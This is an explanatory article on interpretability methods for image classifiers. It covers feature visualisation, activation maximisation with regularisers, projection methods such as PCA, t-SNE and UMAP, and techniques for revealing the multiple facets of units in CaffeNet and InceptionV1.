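# Visualising the distinct facets of neural network features: feature visualisation and activation projections

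## Facets, feature visualisation and projections: the basic ideas

Feature visualisation studies a neural network by generating inputs, usually images, that strongly activate a chosen part of it. Projection methods take the thousands of numbers that the network computes internally for each real image and plot them in two or three dimensions. One part of a network often responds to several quite different kinds of input, called facets, and a single picture or label for that part leaves most of them out. Researchers have used both methods to address this problem.

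Feature visualisation takes its logic from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for bars of light in certain positions and orientations. According to *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and co-workers brought this approach to artificial networks in 2009, when they began to compute images that strongly activate a neuron instead of searching for them. Projection is older, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates it to at least 1991, when Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis to the internal states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word.

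### Units, layers and activation space

A neural network performs a series of simple arithmetic steps. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from earlier neurons by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons at the same stage form a layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

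Much of the early work on facets uses CaffeNet, a close variant of the image classifier AlexNet. It was trained on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 classes. The last three layers of CaffeNet have 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons, and each of the final thousand stands for one class, such as "bell pepper". A softmax function then turns the outputs of these thousand neurons into probabilities that add up to one. The earlier layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position of the image. The grid of responses from one filter is called a channel. CaffeNet's third convolutional layer has 384 channels, so it holds 384 numbers for each position.

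A unit is any single number that the network computes: the activation of a neuron, the average activation of a channel, or a class output. According to *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, units in the first convolutional layers respond to edges and simple textures, those in the middle layers to more complex patterns, and those in the last layers to objects and parts of objects.

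Looking at units one at a time hides how they work together, which is easier to see geometrically. If each unit in a layer is an axis, the 4,096 activations that one photograph produces in a layer of 4,096 neurons are the coordinates of a single point, and a whole dataset is a cloud of points in the layer's activation space. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units. For example, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, added a neuron that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, and the image they computed for the sum was a black-and-white mosaic.

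Researchers disagree somewhat about whether single neurons deserve special treatment among these directions. Christian Szegedy and co-workers found that random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons, while David Bau, Bolei Zhou and co-workers later found that neurons were more often interpretable. Olah and colleagues mostly side with the later result, since random directions often looked interpretable to them, but at a lower rate than neurons. Before the softmax, a class output is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, plus a constant. It therefore measures how far a point lies along one direction of that layer's activation space, and nothing else about the point affects it.

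### Facets and polysemantic units

A facet is one of the distinct kinds of input that make the same unit respond strongly. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give the example of a "bell pepper" output, which has to respond to green, red and orange peppers, to single peppers and heaps of them, and to whole and cut ones. A "grocery store" output has to respond to both rows of produce and the front of the shop. Hidden units, those between the input and the output, have facets too. One face-detecting unit responded to human faces and to lions. Human brains seem to be similar. Neuroscientists have found a neuron that responds to photographs of the actress Halle Berry in costume and also to her name in print.

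Red and green peppers look different, but they are the same concept. Some units respond to things that don't all belong to one concept, like the hidden unit for which Olah and colleagues obtained images of cats, foxes and cars. Such a unit is polysemantic, while a unit that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. Every polysemantic unit has several facets, but a monosemantic unit can also have many.

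If a unit's facets all belong to bell peppers, "bell pepper" is an accurate name for the unit, and listing the facets adds detail. But if the facets are cats and cars, no single name is accurate, and a high activation alone isn't enough to tell which of the two was in the picture.

Telling facets of one concept from separate concepts is harder than these examples suggest. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic when two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and altering those activations changes the network's behaviour with respect to both. Pictures alone cannot show that the second condition holds. Their definition of a concept, a distinct and reusable piece of information, also allows for concepts that people have no word for, so a mixture that looks absurd to a person may be coherent inside the network. For a class output, the training labels determine the answer, because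 someone decided that produce and storefronts both count as grocery stores. A hidden unit has no label, so whether human and lion faces are two facets of "face" or two concepts depends on how finely one divides concepts.

Researchers have also not settled why polysemantic units exist. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network encodes more features than a layer has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, and point to work by Victor Lecomte and co-workers in which polysemantic neurons appeared even when there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

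### Making an image for a unit

The simplest way to find out what activates a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those with the highest activations. These dataset examples are real images, but they are ambiguous. *Learned Features* describes a channel whose top images show a dog and a tennis ball, so the network may be reacting to the dog, the ball or both. Dataset examples can also miss facets, because researchers commonly look at the top nine images, and all nine may come from the same facet.

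Activation maximisation makes a new image instead. It looks for the image x* that solves

x* = argmax [ a(x) − R(x) ]

where a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, R(x) is a regulariser, and argmax means the x for which the bracket is largest. A regulariser is a penalty on images that look unnatural, the simplest form of what researchers call an image prior. The search usually starts from random noise and repeats one small step many times:

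new x = x + ε₁ × (gradient of a) − ε₂ × (gradient of R)

The gradient of the activation a gives, for each colour value of each pixel, how much a would rise if that value rose slightly. The constants ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes. The method is the same gradient-based optimisation used to train networks, except that it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Olah and colleagues took 2,560 steps for most of their images.

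Without R, the method fails. For CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output, Nguyen and colleagues show an image that the network confidently classifies as a bell pepper but in which a person sees only coloured static. A CaffeNet input has 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, or about 155,000 numbers, and natural photographs are a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Each pixel can change independently of its neighbours, so the search can accumulate thousands of minute changes that each raise the activation a little, and nothing pushes them to form an object. Pooling layers, which shrink the grid of responses, and convolutions that skip positions also contribute by leaving checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Olah and colleagues suspect that these patterns account for an important part of the noise, but say they do not fully understand it. The static is closely related to adversarial examples,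 such as a photograph of a school bus that the network labels "ostrich" after changes too slight to matter to a person.

Feature visualisation often uses three simple regularisers. Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Blur smooths the image slightly at every step so that fine noise cannot build up. Jitter randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, which favours patterns that still excite the unit when they move.

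All three have limits. Total variation and blur suppress real edges along with the noise. They also improve an image only locally, so an optimised "bell pepper" may contain several scattered shiny green fragments but no whole pepper. Stronger priors, which a second model learns from real photographs, produce far more realistic pictures, but it is then unclear how much of each picture comes from the network under study and how much from the prior.

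For class outputs, one can also choose whether to maximise the output before the softmax or the probability after it. Olah and colleagues got better images from the output before the softmax. They note that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely, but allow that the softmax may just be hard to optimise through. Nguyen and colleagues see a case for using the probability, because an image that maximises the output before the softmax for "hartebeest", an African antelope, will probably also raise the output for "impala", and so may not show what distinguishes a hartebeest.

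The objective is defined for a single image and does not specify which facet that image should show. Optimisation from different random starts often produces much the same image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune suggested in their 2016 paper that, because the facet is unspecified, different areas of the image may develop towards different facets, such as part of a red pepper in one area and part of a green one in another.

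### Projecting activations onto a few dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads out most. For a layer with d units and a set of n images, it works as follows.

1. Centre the data. For each unit, subtract its average activation over the n images, so that the cloud sits around the origin.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C, a table with d rows and d columns. The entry for units i and j is the average, over the images, of the product of their centred activations. It is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The diagonal holds each unit's own variance.
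3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v for which Cv = λv. Multiplying by C stretches such a vector by the factor λ, its eigenvalue, and leaves it on the same line. The eigenvector with the largest λ is the first principal component (PC), and each later one lies at right angles to those before it.
4. Divide each λ by the sum of them all. This gives the share of the total variance that each component explains.

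An image's score on a component is the dot product of its centred activations with the component's vector, v. Plotting each image's scores on the first two components gives a two-dimensional view of the activations.

PCA finds the directions v of length one that maximise the variance of the cloud, vᵀCv. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that these directions are eigenvectors of C, meaning that Cv = λv, and that the variance along each one is λ.

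Their example uses nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component explained 78.8% of the variance and weighted all nine measurements in the same direction, so it amounted to overall size. The second explained 16.7% and contrasted length with height and width, an aspect of shape. A two-dimensional plot of these scores kept over 95% of the variation and showed a compact group of teeth, thought to be one species, and a looser group from some related animal.

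*A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) lists three assumptions behind PCA: straight directions describe the data well, directions with large variance are the important ones, and the components lie at right angles. A rider on a Ferris wheel breaks the first assumption, because the angle of the wheel completely describes the rider's position, but PCA cannot recover that angle. PCA is also sensitive to scale, so a unit whose activations cover a wide range will skew the first component towards that unit unless the analyst rescales the units beforehand. For neural networks, Barez and colleagues object that much of the interesting information depends on context and does not show up as overall variance, and that the underlying features may overlap instead of lying at right angles.

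Two other methods try to keep neighbouring points together instead of using straight directions. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced one of them, t-SNE, which turns the distances from each point into probabilities of picking each other point as a neighbour. A setting called perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, fixes roughly how many neighbours count. The method then scatters the points on a flat map, computes neighbour probabilities there with a formula that falls off more slowly with distance, and moves the points by gradient descent until the two sets of probabilities match as well as possible. It penalises separating true neighbours much more than placing distant points close together, so groups on the map are better evidence than the distances between groups.

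UMAP has a similar aim. It rescales the distances around each point by how far away that point's nearest neighbours are, joins these local neighbourhoods into one network of weighted links, and arranges the points on a map so that the links between them closely match this network. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) report in *UMAP* that it runs faster than t-SNE and "arguably" preserves more of the global structure. Unlike a step along a principal component, a step to the right on a t-SNE or UMAP map does not correspond to any fixed direction in activation space.

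To turn a map into a list of facets, the analyst divides the points into groups, usually with k-means. This algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The analyst chooses k, and the algorithm returns k groups whether or not the data contain k distinct kinds.

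### A worked example with two facets

A made-up unit with two inputs shows how optimisation and projection treat facets differently. Let the unit's output be h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are activations in the layer below. Photographs of red peppers (facet A) produce the activations (4, 0) and photographs of green peppers (facet B) produce (0, 4), so the unit's output is 4 for both.

Now maximise the output. Without any limit it grows for ever as h₁ and h₂ grow, so suppose that a regulariser holds the point to a distance of 4 from the origin, the same distance as the real peppers. The best point is then about (2.83, 2.83), where the output is 5.66. That beats both facets by 41%, and it is a blend of the two that matches no photograph in the data. Starting the search at a real facet does not help here: from (4, 0) the output rises steadily along the circle until it reaches the same blend. (Real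 networks are not linear in their inputs, and there the starting point can make a difference.)

PCA gives another answer. With one photograph of each kind, the average is (2, 2) and the centred points are (2, −2) and (−2, 2). Each unit has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −4. The first principal component runs along (1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 8, and explains all of the variance. Red peppers score 2.83 on it and green peppers −2.83, so it separates the facets perfectly. Yet moving along it doesn't change the unit's output, because h₁ and h₂ change by equal and opposite amounts.

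If a unit computes a weighted sum and two facets give it the same output, the line between the two facets is at right angles to the unit's weight vector, so the unit's output does not change along that line.

The point is clearer when there is some variation within each facet, for example with the red peppers at (3, 0) and (5, 0) and the green ones at (0, 3) and (0, 5). The first component still runs along (1, −1) and now explains 94% of the variance, while the second runs along (1, 1) and explains the remaining 6%. The unit's outputs are 3, 5, 3 and 5, and they vary only along the second component, which an analyst would be likely to discard. Shlens calls the belief that large variance marks important structure "a strong, and sometimes, incorrect assumption". Here the assumption holds for telling red peppers from green ones, but not for finding what drives the unit.

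Optimisation shows what raises a unit's output, but it doesn't use the positions of the real peppers. Projecting the inputs that raise the output with PCA shows how they differ from one another, without using the unit's weights. Making a picture of the red pepper alone therefore requires finding (4, 0) in the data first and then keeping the optimiser near it.

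## One image per cluster: the grocery store unit

An obvious way to look for facets is to run the optimiser from several random images and see whether it ends at different images. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues tried this in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), which introduced activation maximisation. They trained two kinds of three-layer network without labels, on 2.5 million images of handwritten digits and on 100,000 patches of natural photographs, each 12 by 12 pixels. For each unit, they started from random pixels and followed the gradient. After every step, they rescaled the image so that its distance from the origin in pixel space matched the average for the real examples, much like the fixed distance in the made-up pepper example.

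Most of the nine random starts gave roughly the same pattern for a given unit, and the final activations were close too. This surprised the researchers, because a unit in the third layer is a complicated function of the pixels and could have many peaks. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or such units tend to have one dominant peak.

When the patches were made modestly larger, at 20 by 20 pixels, the search no longer converged on a single answer. Erhan and colleagues attributed this to the greater complexity of the larger images. The earlier agreement between starts may therefore have been due more to the images being tiny and simple than to how units behave in general. Later papers tend to cite the agreement without mentioning this exception.

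Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, were more hopeful about random starts, arguing that the variation among the resulting images shows which changes have little effect on a unit. But their clearest evidence of facets came from a live display of every activation in a near-copy of AlexNet as it processed a webcam feed or a photograph. In this display, the face-detecting channel responded to lions and to a cat, although its top nine dataset examples were all human. Another channel responded most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. Its top nine images contained no flowers, though its optimised images contained traces of them.

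### Styles within a class

Wei, Zhou and colleagues were probably the first to deliberately visualise the facets of a class, in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN* (2015). They called the facets "styles", and their examples included different styles of orange and pool table.

Their method works on the two layers just below the class outputs of an AlexNet-type network, known as fc6 and fc7. The gradient that activation maximisation follows passes through both on its way back to the image, so it is a product:

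gradient of the class output = w · m₇ · W₇ · m₆ · W₆ · m₅ · (gradient of the last convolutional layer)

Here w holds the weights from fc7 to the class output, W₇ and W₆ are the weights into fc7 and fc6, and each m is a mask, a list of ones and zeros showing which units of a layer are active. A unit with a zero passes no gradient back to the image. The image normally determines the masks, but Wei and colleagues set them by hand so that the gradient could travel only through the units they chose.

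They found that when every unit may contribute, the optimiser draws a composite of parts from different styles all over the image. They also pointed out that the class outputs are weighted sums of the fc7 activations, which helps explain the blending. If two photographs both get the top label "orange", any weighted average of their fc7 codes would get it too, so the last layer does not penalise blends.

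To draw one style, Wei and colleagues first grouped the fc7 codes of a class's training images using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each code as a sum of non-negative amounts of a few recurring patterns. They then maximised the class output while applying the fc7 mask of a single pattern. The images for different patterns differed in scale, colour, condition or content.

Masks had an effect even without any grouping. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random half of the units in fc6 and fc7 at each step. Wei and colleagues imitated it by drawing random masks and running the optimiser from two random images for each. Changing the mask changed the object's pose, species, layout or scale, while the choice of starting image mattered less. This fits what Erhan and colleagues had found, and suggests that the facet depends more on which hidden units carry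 the gradient than on the starting image. However, Wei and colleagues compared only a small set of pictures and did not measure the differences.

They could also restrict the gradient to certain positions in the last convolutional layer. For "terrier", this produced dog heads at every position they tried. For "monastery", it produced domes near the top of the image, windows in the middle and doors at the bottom.

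Later papers describe this method differently. Nguyen and colleagues described it in 2016 as masking out pathways, whereas *Feature Visualization* describes it as clustering the activations and optimising towards the cluster centres. The original paper clusters and then masks, so each account is partly right. The second is closer to the software. According to *mNeuron*, the page for Wei, Zhou and colleagues' visualisation program, the program clusters the responses, picks the most active units in each cluster, and maximises their total activation. The masked version still maximises "orange", whereas the software maximises a group of hidden units, which raises the "orange" output only as far as those units feed it.

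Nguyen and colleagues also objected that the method had shown only two facets per output and had no systematic way to find them all. The first objection is slightly unfair, since Wei and colleagues used three styles of angora cat to repaint the head of a Persian cat in a photograph. They also extracted six patterns from 180 photographs of tomatoes. One pattern ranked the tomatoes roughly by how cut up they were, and another by how good they were to eat, although the method had no access to labels such as "diced" or "mouldy".

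### Multifaceted feature visualisation

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's 2016 method changes only the optimiser's starting image, not the network's pathways. It has six steps for a class output of CaffeNet, such as "grocery store".

1. Run all the training images of the class, about 1,300, through the network and record the fc7 code of each, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Reduce each code from 4,096 numbers to 50 with PCA.
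3. Place the images on a flat map with t-SNE.
4. Divide the map into k clusters with k-means, where k is 10.
5. For each cluster, take the 15 images nearest the centre and average them pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximisation on the class output, starting from this average instead of from random noise.

The result is ten pictures, one per cluster. Each picture starts from an average of 15 photographs, which is a blur with some overall colour and layout, such as green below and blue above. Nguyen and colleagues also tried starting from 1, 50, 100 and 200 images, and thought 15 worked best. The regularisers are total variation and jitter.

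Hidden units have no class label, so the method takes the 2% of validation images that activate the unit most (1,000 of 50,000) and records their codes in the unit's own layer instead of fc7. A convolutional unit responds to only part of an image, so the method uses patches, and the code for each patch is the set of activations of all channels at one position. Selecting fewer images, from 0.05% (25) to 0.3% (150), brought no visible improvement.

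For "grocery store", the method produced images of rows of produce in different colours, a scene with a cashier, and a shopfront seen from the car park. For "movie theater", it produced an interior with rows of seats and a stage, and the front of the building by day and by night. The ten images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on white, a group of red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. One facet of "bow tie" showed cats wearing bow ties.

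CaffeNet's first label for one of the grocery pictures was "custard apple", and for another it was "fig", with "grocery store" second in both cases. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs. Many images in the grocery class show little except fruit or vegetables and could just as well belong to the class for that fruit or vegetable, so the network may have learned to give both labels a high probability. This explanation is plausible, but the objective also contributes. The optimiser raised the "grocery store" output before the softmax, which does nothing to keep the "fig" output down, as with the hartebeest and the impala. Maximising the logarithm of the softmax probability, which Nguyen and colleagues recommend in their 2019 survey, might have added more of the shop to the pictures, although they do not report trying it on this unit.

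The method also illustrated how facets change with depth. Units in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. In the third layer, facets differed slightly, mostly in rotation, pose and colour. In higher layers, they differed in the number of objects and finally in the kind of scene, such as a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches in the distance. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the trend to invariance, meaning that units in higher layers keep responding when the image changes a lot. Part of the trend may have a simpler explanation, since a unit in the first layers receives input from only a small patch of the image, which can hold an edge or a texture but not both the inside and the outside of a cinema. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the example units by hand to show variety, so the pictures don't measure how strong the trend is.

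### The "something underwater" unit

The hidden units in fc6 and fc7 did not fit this pattern. One fc6 unit gave a picture that looked like a turtle combined with a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated it most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so Nguyen and colleagues suggested calling it a "something underwater" unit. But the clusters made from its top 1,000 images also contained bells, human faces and trucks. Even when the optimiser started from an average of faces or of cars, it produced much the same turtle with goggles.

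Nguyen and colleagues offer two main explanations, which could both be true. The clusters may be impure, in which case a larger k might separate turtles from divers. Or the unit may respond to a mixture or to an abstract concept, because it helps classify many kinds of image. Impure clusters can't explain the whole result, because faces and cars were already in different clusters and the optimiser still reached the turtle from both.

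Nguyen and colleagues tried to determine what the unit detects by using two attribution methods, which score each pixel of a real photograph by how much it contributed to the unit's activation. One method gave mostly noise. The other highlighted the outlines of divers, sharks and turtles, but also of a metal bell, human heads and car wheels. The unit might therefore detect a rounded outline, vaguely like a pair of goggles, and have no special connection with water. They concluded that it is unclear what the unit detects.

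Using the top 1,000 images adds to the difficulty, because the 1,000th may activate a unit far less than the first. The bells and trucks may therefore be weak responses instead of facets. The validation set has only 50 images of each class, so at least 950 of the top 1,000 images for any class output belong to other classes. For example, one cluster for the "ostrich" output contained mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes.

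### When the optimiser leaves its starting point

In the worked example with two inputs, every starting point led to the same blend of red and green pepper. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this also happens in a real network. They blended two photographs from different clusters of the same class in steps, making eight intermediate images, and ran the optimiser from all ten images.

For "ostrich", one photograph showed heads against a blue sky and the other showed birds far away on a grassy plain. Each result matched one type or the other, not a mix of the two. The "ostrich" output therefore seems to have at least two separate peaks, and the starting image determines which one the optimiser climbs. The starting image has little other effect, since the optimiser redrew the birds entirely and put in more than one ostrich at both ends of the series.

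The fishing reel test was less orderly. Starting from a photograph of a fisherman against water and sky, at one end of the series, the optimiser produced a close-up of a reel. It produced the fisherman only from the third image in the series, which was already partly a photograph of a fish on grass. Nguyen and colleagues had no explanation for this. Starting from the fish photograph at the other end, the optimiser added more fish and no reels, although it was maximising "reel". The network had apparently learned to treat a fish as evidence of fishing tackle.

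With peppers the method failed in another way. From a stuffed pepper or one cut open, the optimiser drew what looked like a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- Stuffed and whole peppers share so much, such as colour and shiny skin, that the starting image gives too weak a push towards stuffing.
- The network never learned to connect stuffing with bell peppers.
- Whole peppers are much more common in the training images, so their peak is wider and steeper and draws in more starting points.

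Only the second explanation concerns what the network recognises as a pepper. The first and third concern the route the optimiser takes, and stuffing could still raise the output if either were true. The experiments do not separate these explanations, but it could help to cover the stuffing in real photographs and check whether the "bell pepper" output falls.

The most extreme failures again came from hidden units in the fully connected layers. For one unit, the optimiser produced a yellow dog both when it started from a white photocopier and when it started from a truck. Both starting images came from clusters of images that activate the unit, so either the visualisation lost two real facets or the clusters contained images that activate it only weakly. Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a penalty for moving away from the average image's code in a high layer such as fc7, but this did not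 improve the results in early experiments.

Leaving the starting point can also correct for a spurious cluster. The optimiser for "ostrich" started from the cluster of dogs, cows and giraffes, which was never a facet of ostriches, and drew an ostrich. But the optimiser can leave a real facet in the same way, so a picture that doesn't match its cluster is not enough to tell whether the facet is spurious or the optimiser failed to draw a real one.

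Nguyen and colleagues were also unsure why average images work when they do. The average may supply a general layout of colours, to which the optimiser adds matching details. Or it may contain faint copies of all 15 photographs, of which the optimiser recovers one or a few. The snapping of the ostrich blends fits the second explanation, while the pictures made from 15 images fit the first, because the optimiser often did not follow the strongest outline in the average. In one case it produced a cheeseburger smaller than the blur it started from. Nguyen and colleagues considered neither observation conclusive.

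### Which step finds the facets

The projection finds the facets before the optimisation starts, and the optimisation then draws them. For a class output, the first five steps do not use the output itself. They select photographs by their training labels and cluster them by their fc7 codes. Changing all the weights from fc7 to "bell pepper" would therefore not change the ten clusters, as long as the rest of the network stayed the same.

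This matters because fc7 encodes much more than whether an image shows a pepper. As in the worked example, photographs that activate the output equally can still differ in other ways, and any of these differences can separate the clusters. Three of the bell pepper clusters contain green peppers with different surroundings, and several fishing reel clusters differ mainly in the background, which is white, dark, ocean blue or forest green. If the background has no effect on the output, these clusters are groups of photographs rather than meaningful facets of the unit. The seats and the façade of a cinema are a stronger case, because the photographs have few parts in common and the output has to respond to both.

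For hidden units, the method is more closely tied to the unit, because the unit's own activation selects the images. The clusters still depend on the whole layer.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a synthesised image can show what a unit has learned about a class, which a map of real photographs cannot. From the improved pictures, they conclude that networks trained only to classify also learn "the global structure, details, and context of objects". The average images complicate this conclusion because they already contain the layout and colours of real photographs. The "milk can" example partly separates what the photographs contribute from what the network contributes. A technique that favours the centre of the image produced a single milk can without any real surroundings. When the optimiser started from an average of 15 photographs that contained a blurry brown surface, it drew a milk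 can on a table. The brown area came from the photographs, but the network probably supplied the rest, since neither total variation nor jitter contains any information about tables.

According to *Feature Visualization*, methods that start from a dataset split facets more naturally than methods that simply force images to differ, but they may be less useful for predicting what a network will do with different data. A facet missing from the 1,300 training photographs has no cluster, so it gets no image.

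Nguyen and colleagues judged the quality of their pictures only by eye. They compared them with pictures from earlier methods, using classes that the earlier papers had already shown, and believed that their own had more natural colours and more coherent objects. They called this "a subjective judgement" and invited readers to decide for themselves. Three years later, in the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues listed their method among several attempts at diversity that had "limited success" and brought extra settings to choose. According to *VITAL* (2025), a paper on a newer method that uses human studies alongside other metrics, the field still lacked exhaustive benchmarks and clearly defined metrics.

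### Choosing the number of facets

Nguyen and colleagues set the number of pictures, k, by hand, using ten for every class. They call finding the true number of facets automatically an important open question. The choice of k also affects which picture represents a unit. When they showed one facet per class, they chose the largest cluster, but noted that a cluster may be large because it holds the most typical images or because it holds leftover images that k-means could not divide.

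Choosing k by looking at the t-SNE map is risky. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data whose clusters are barely separated. This can happen because t-SNE computes neighbour probabilities by turning each squared distance into an exponential and dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all the other points. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels, so the map stays the same.

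Suppose that images of the same kind are 1 apart and images of different kinds are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101 and 109. The distances are now about 10.05 and 10.44, a difference of only 4%, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same map. The order of the neighbours hasn't changed, so the groups on the map still contain the images that are closest together. But the map cannot show how distinct the groups are. For the grocery store unit, this means that rows of produce probably do belong together, but ten well-separated clusters on the map would not be evidence of ten distinct kinds of image.

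Later methods use a rule to determine the number of clusters instead of fixing k in advance. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) clusters a unit's top 100 images by their distances in activation space, with a distance threshold of 15. It reports separate clusters for a unit that responds to apples, sports and net-like patterns, and a single cluster for another unit. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and a lower one would presumably give more clusters. *DUNE* (2026) uses an algorithm that sets the number of clusters for each unit, from one to eight in its examples.

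Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score. For each image, the score compares a, the average distance to the other images in its own cluster, with b, the average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. It equals (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so it is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart, and negative when an image lies closer to another cluster than to its own. They compute the average score for several numbers of clusters and keep the number that scores highest. This removes the need to set k by hand, but the score is defined only for two or more clusters, so on its own it cannot show that a unit has just one facet.

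Even a reliable count of the clusters would not show whether they are facets of one concept or separate concepts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a study of language models, contrasts a neuron for knives, forks and spoons with one for dice and poetry, but calls the distinction subjective for now.

Ji and colleagues add a check that the grocery store pictures lacked. They crop a unit's top 20 images to the regions that activate it, cluster these regions, and use a model trained on images and text to suggest concepts for each cluster. They then generate new pictures of each concept and measure how often these activate the unit strongly. For one unit in the image classifier ResNet-18, the concepts suggested from the top images included "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the new pictures of beards and 98% for those of curly coats. Across the units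 they tested in a larger network, ResNet-50, their concepts had an average rate of 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. A high rate doesn't prove that the unit responds to the coat itself, because a generated picture of a curly coat presumably also shows much of the dog. A low rate is more informative because it casts doubt on a concept that had looked convincing in the top images.

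## Asking the optimiser for different images: InceptionV1 and CLIP

Multifaceted feature visualisation relies on a dataset to find the facets, and the optimised image often stops showing the facet it started from. Another approach optimises several images at once, with an objective that penalises similarity between them. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert tried this on InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on ImageNet. In this network, "mixed4a 143" means channel 143 of the layer mixed4a.

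### The diversity term

Their measure of resemblance comes from style transfer, a technique that repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. It compares the textures in two images and ignores where in the image they are. For each image, the method computes a Gram matrix G, a table with one row and one column for every channel in a layer. Each entry multiplies the activations of two channels at each position and adds up the products:

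G(i, j) = Σ over positions (x, y) of layer[x, y, i] × layer[x, y, j]

The entry is large when channels i and j often fire strongly in the same places. To compare images a and b, the method writes out each matrix as one long list, vec(G), and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The diversity term is minus the sum of these cosines over all pairs of images:

C = − Σ over a, Σ over b ≠ a of [ vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b) ] / ( ‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖ )

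The optimiser then maximises the unit's activation on all the images together with the diversity term C, which is given a weight. For a unit that responds to balls, one of the examples below, the article's accompanying software optimises four images of 128 by 128 pixels and gives C a weight of 100.

Suppose a layer has two positions, left and right, and two channels, one for stripes and one for spots. If both channels fire on the left with an activation of 1, all four entries of G are 1. If both fire on the right instead, G is the same and the cosine is 1, so the term does not reward moving a pattern across the image. If the stripes are on the left and the spots on the right, G has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its cosine with the first matrix is 0.71. An image with only stripes and one with only spots have a cosine of 0. The term therefore rewards new textures and new combinations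 of textures, but not higher contrast, because doubling every activation multiplies G by four and leaves the cosine unchanged.

The diversity term can recover both facets of the made-up pepper unit, but it can also add a false one. With a single image, the optimiser always ended at a blend of red peppers, at (4, 0), and green ones, at (0, 4). With two images and a diversity term of weight 10, measured on the unit's two non-negative inputs, the best pair is about (4.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 4.0), almost exactly a red pepper and a green one. With three images, the best set is (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2.83, 2.83), so the blend appears again as a third "facet" that matches no photograph.

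The optimised images would be the same even if every pepper in the dataset were red, so someone still has to check whether real photographs activate the unit in the same ways.

### Fur, balls, cats and cars

Such a check led Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert to conclude that the unit mixed4a 143 responds mostly to the texture of fur. Ordinary optimisation had given an image with two eyes and edges that all curved downwards, which had suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this conclusion, and included a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

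In higher layers, the term can bring out different objects, such as several types of ball for mixed5a 9. But Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe two shortcomings. The pressure to be different can add unrelated artefacts, such as eyes, and it can make the images differ in unnatural ways. A person might want separate pictures of a football, a golf ball and a tennis ball, but the objective doesn't require the optimiser to divide balls up like that. They add that the term can take many forms, whose benefits are not yet well understood.

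The artefacts also weaken one of the main arguments for feature visualisation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that a synthesised image establishes a causal link, because everything in it was added to make the unit fire more. With a diversity term this is no longer strictly true, because a detail can also appear because it makes one image differ from the others. Erasing the detail and checking whether the activation falls would show which reason applies.

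This caveat is relevant to the best-known example, mixed4e 55, the unit whose visualisations showed cats, foxes and cars. In the 2020 article, Olah and colleagues say it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The unit may detect a single feature that these share, since headlights look a bit like eyes, just as the "something underwater" unit may detect a rounded outline.

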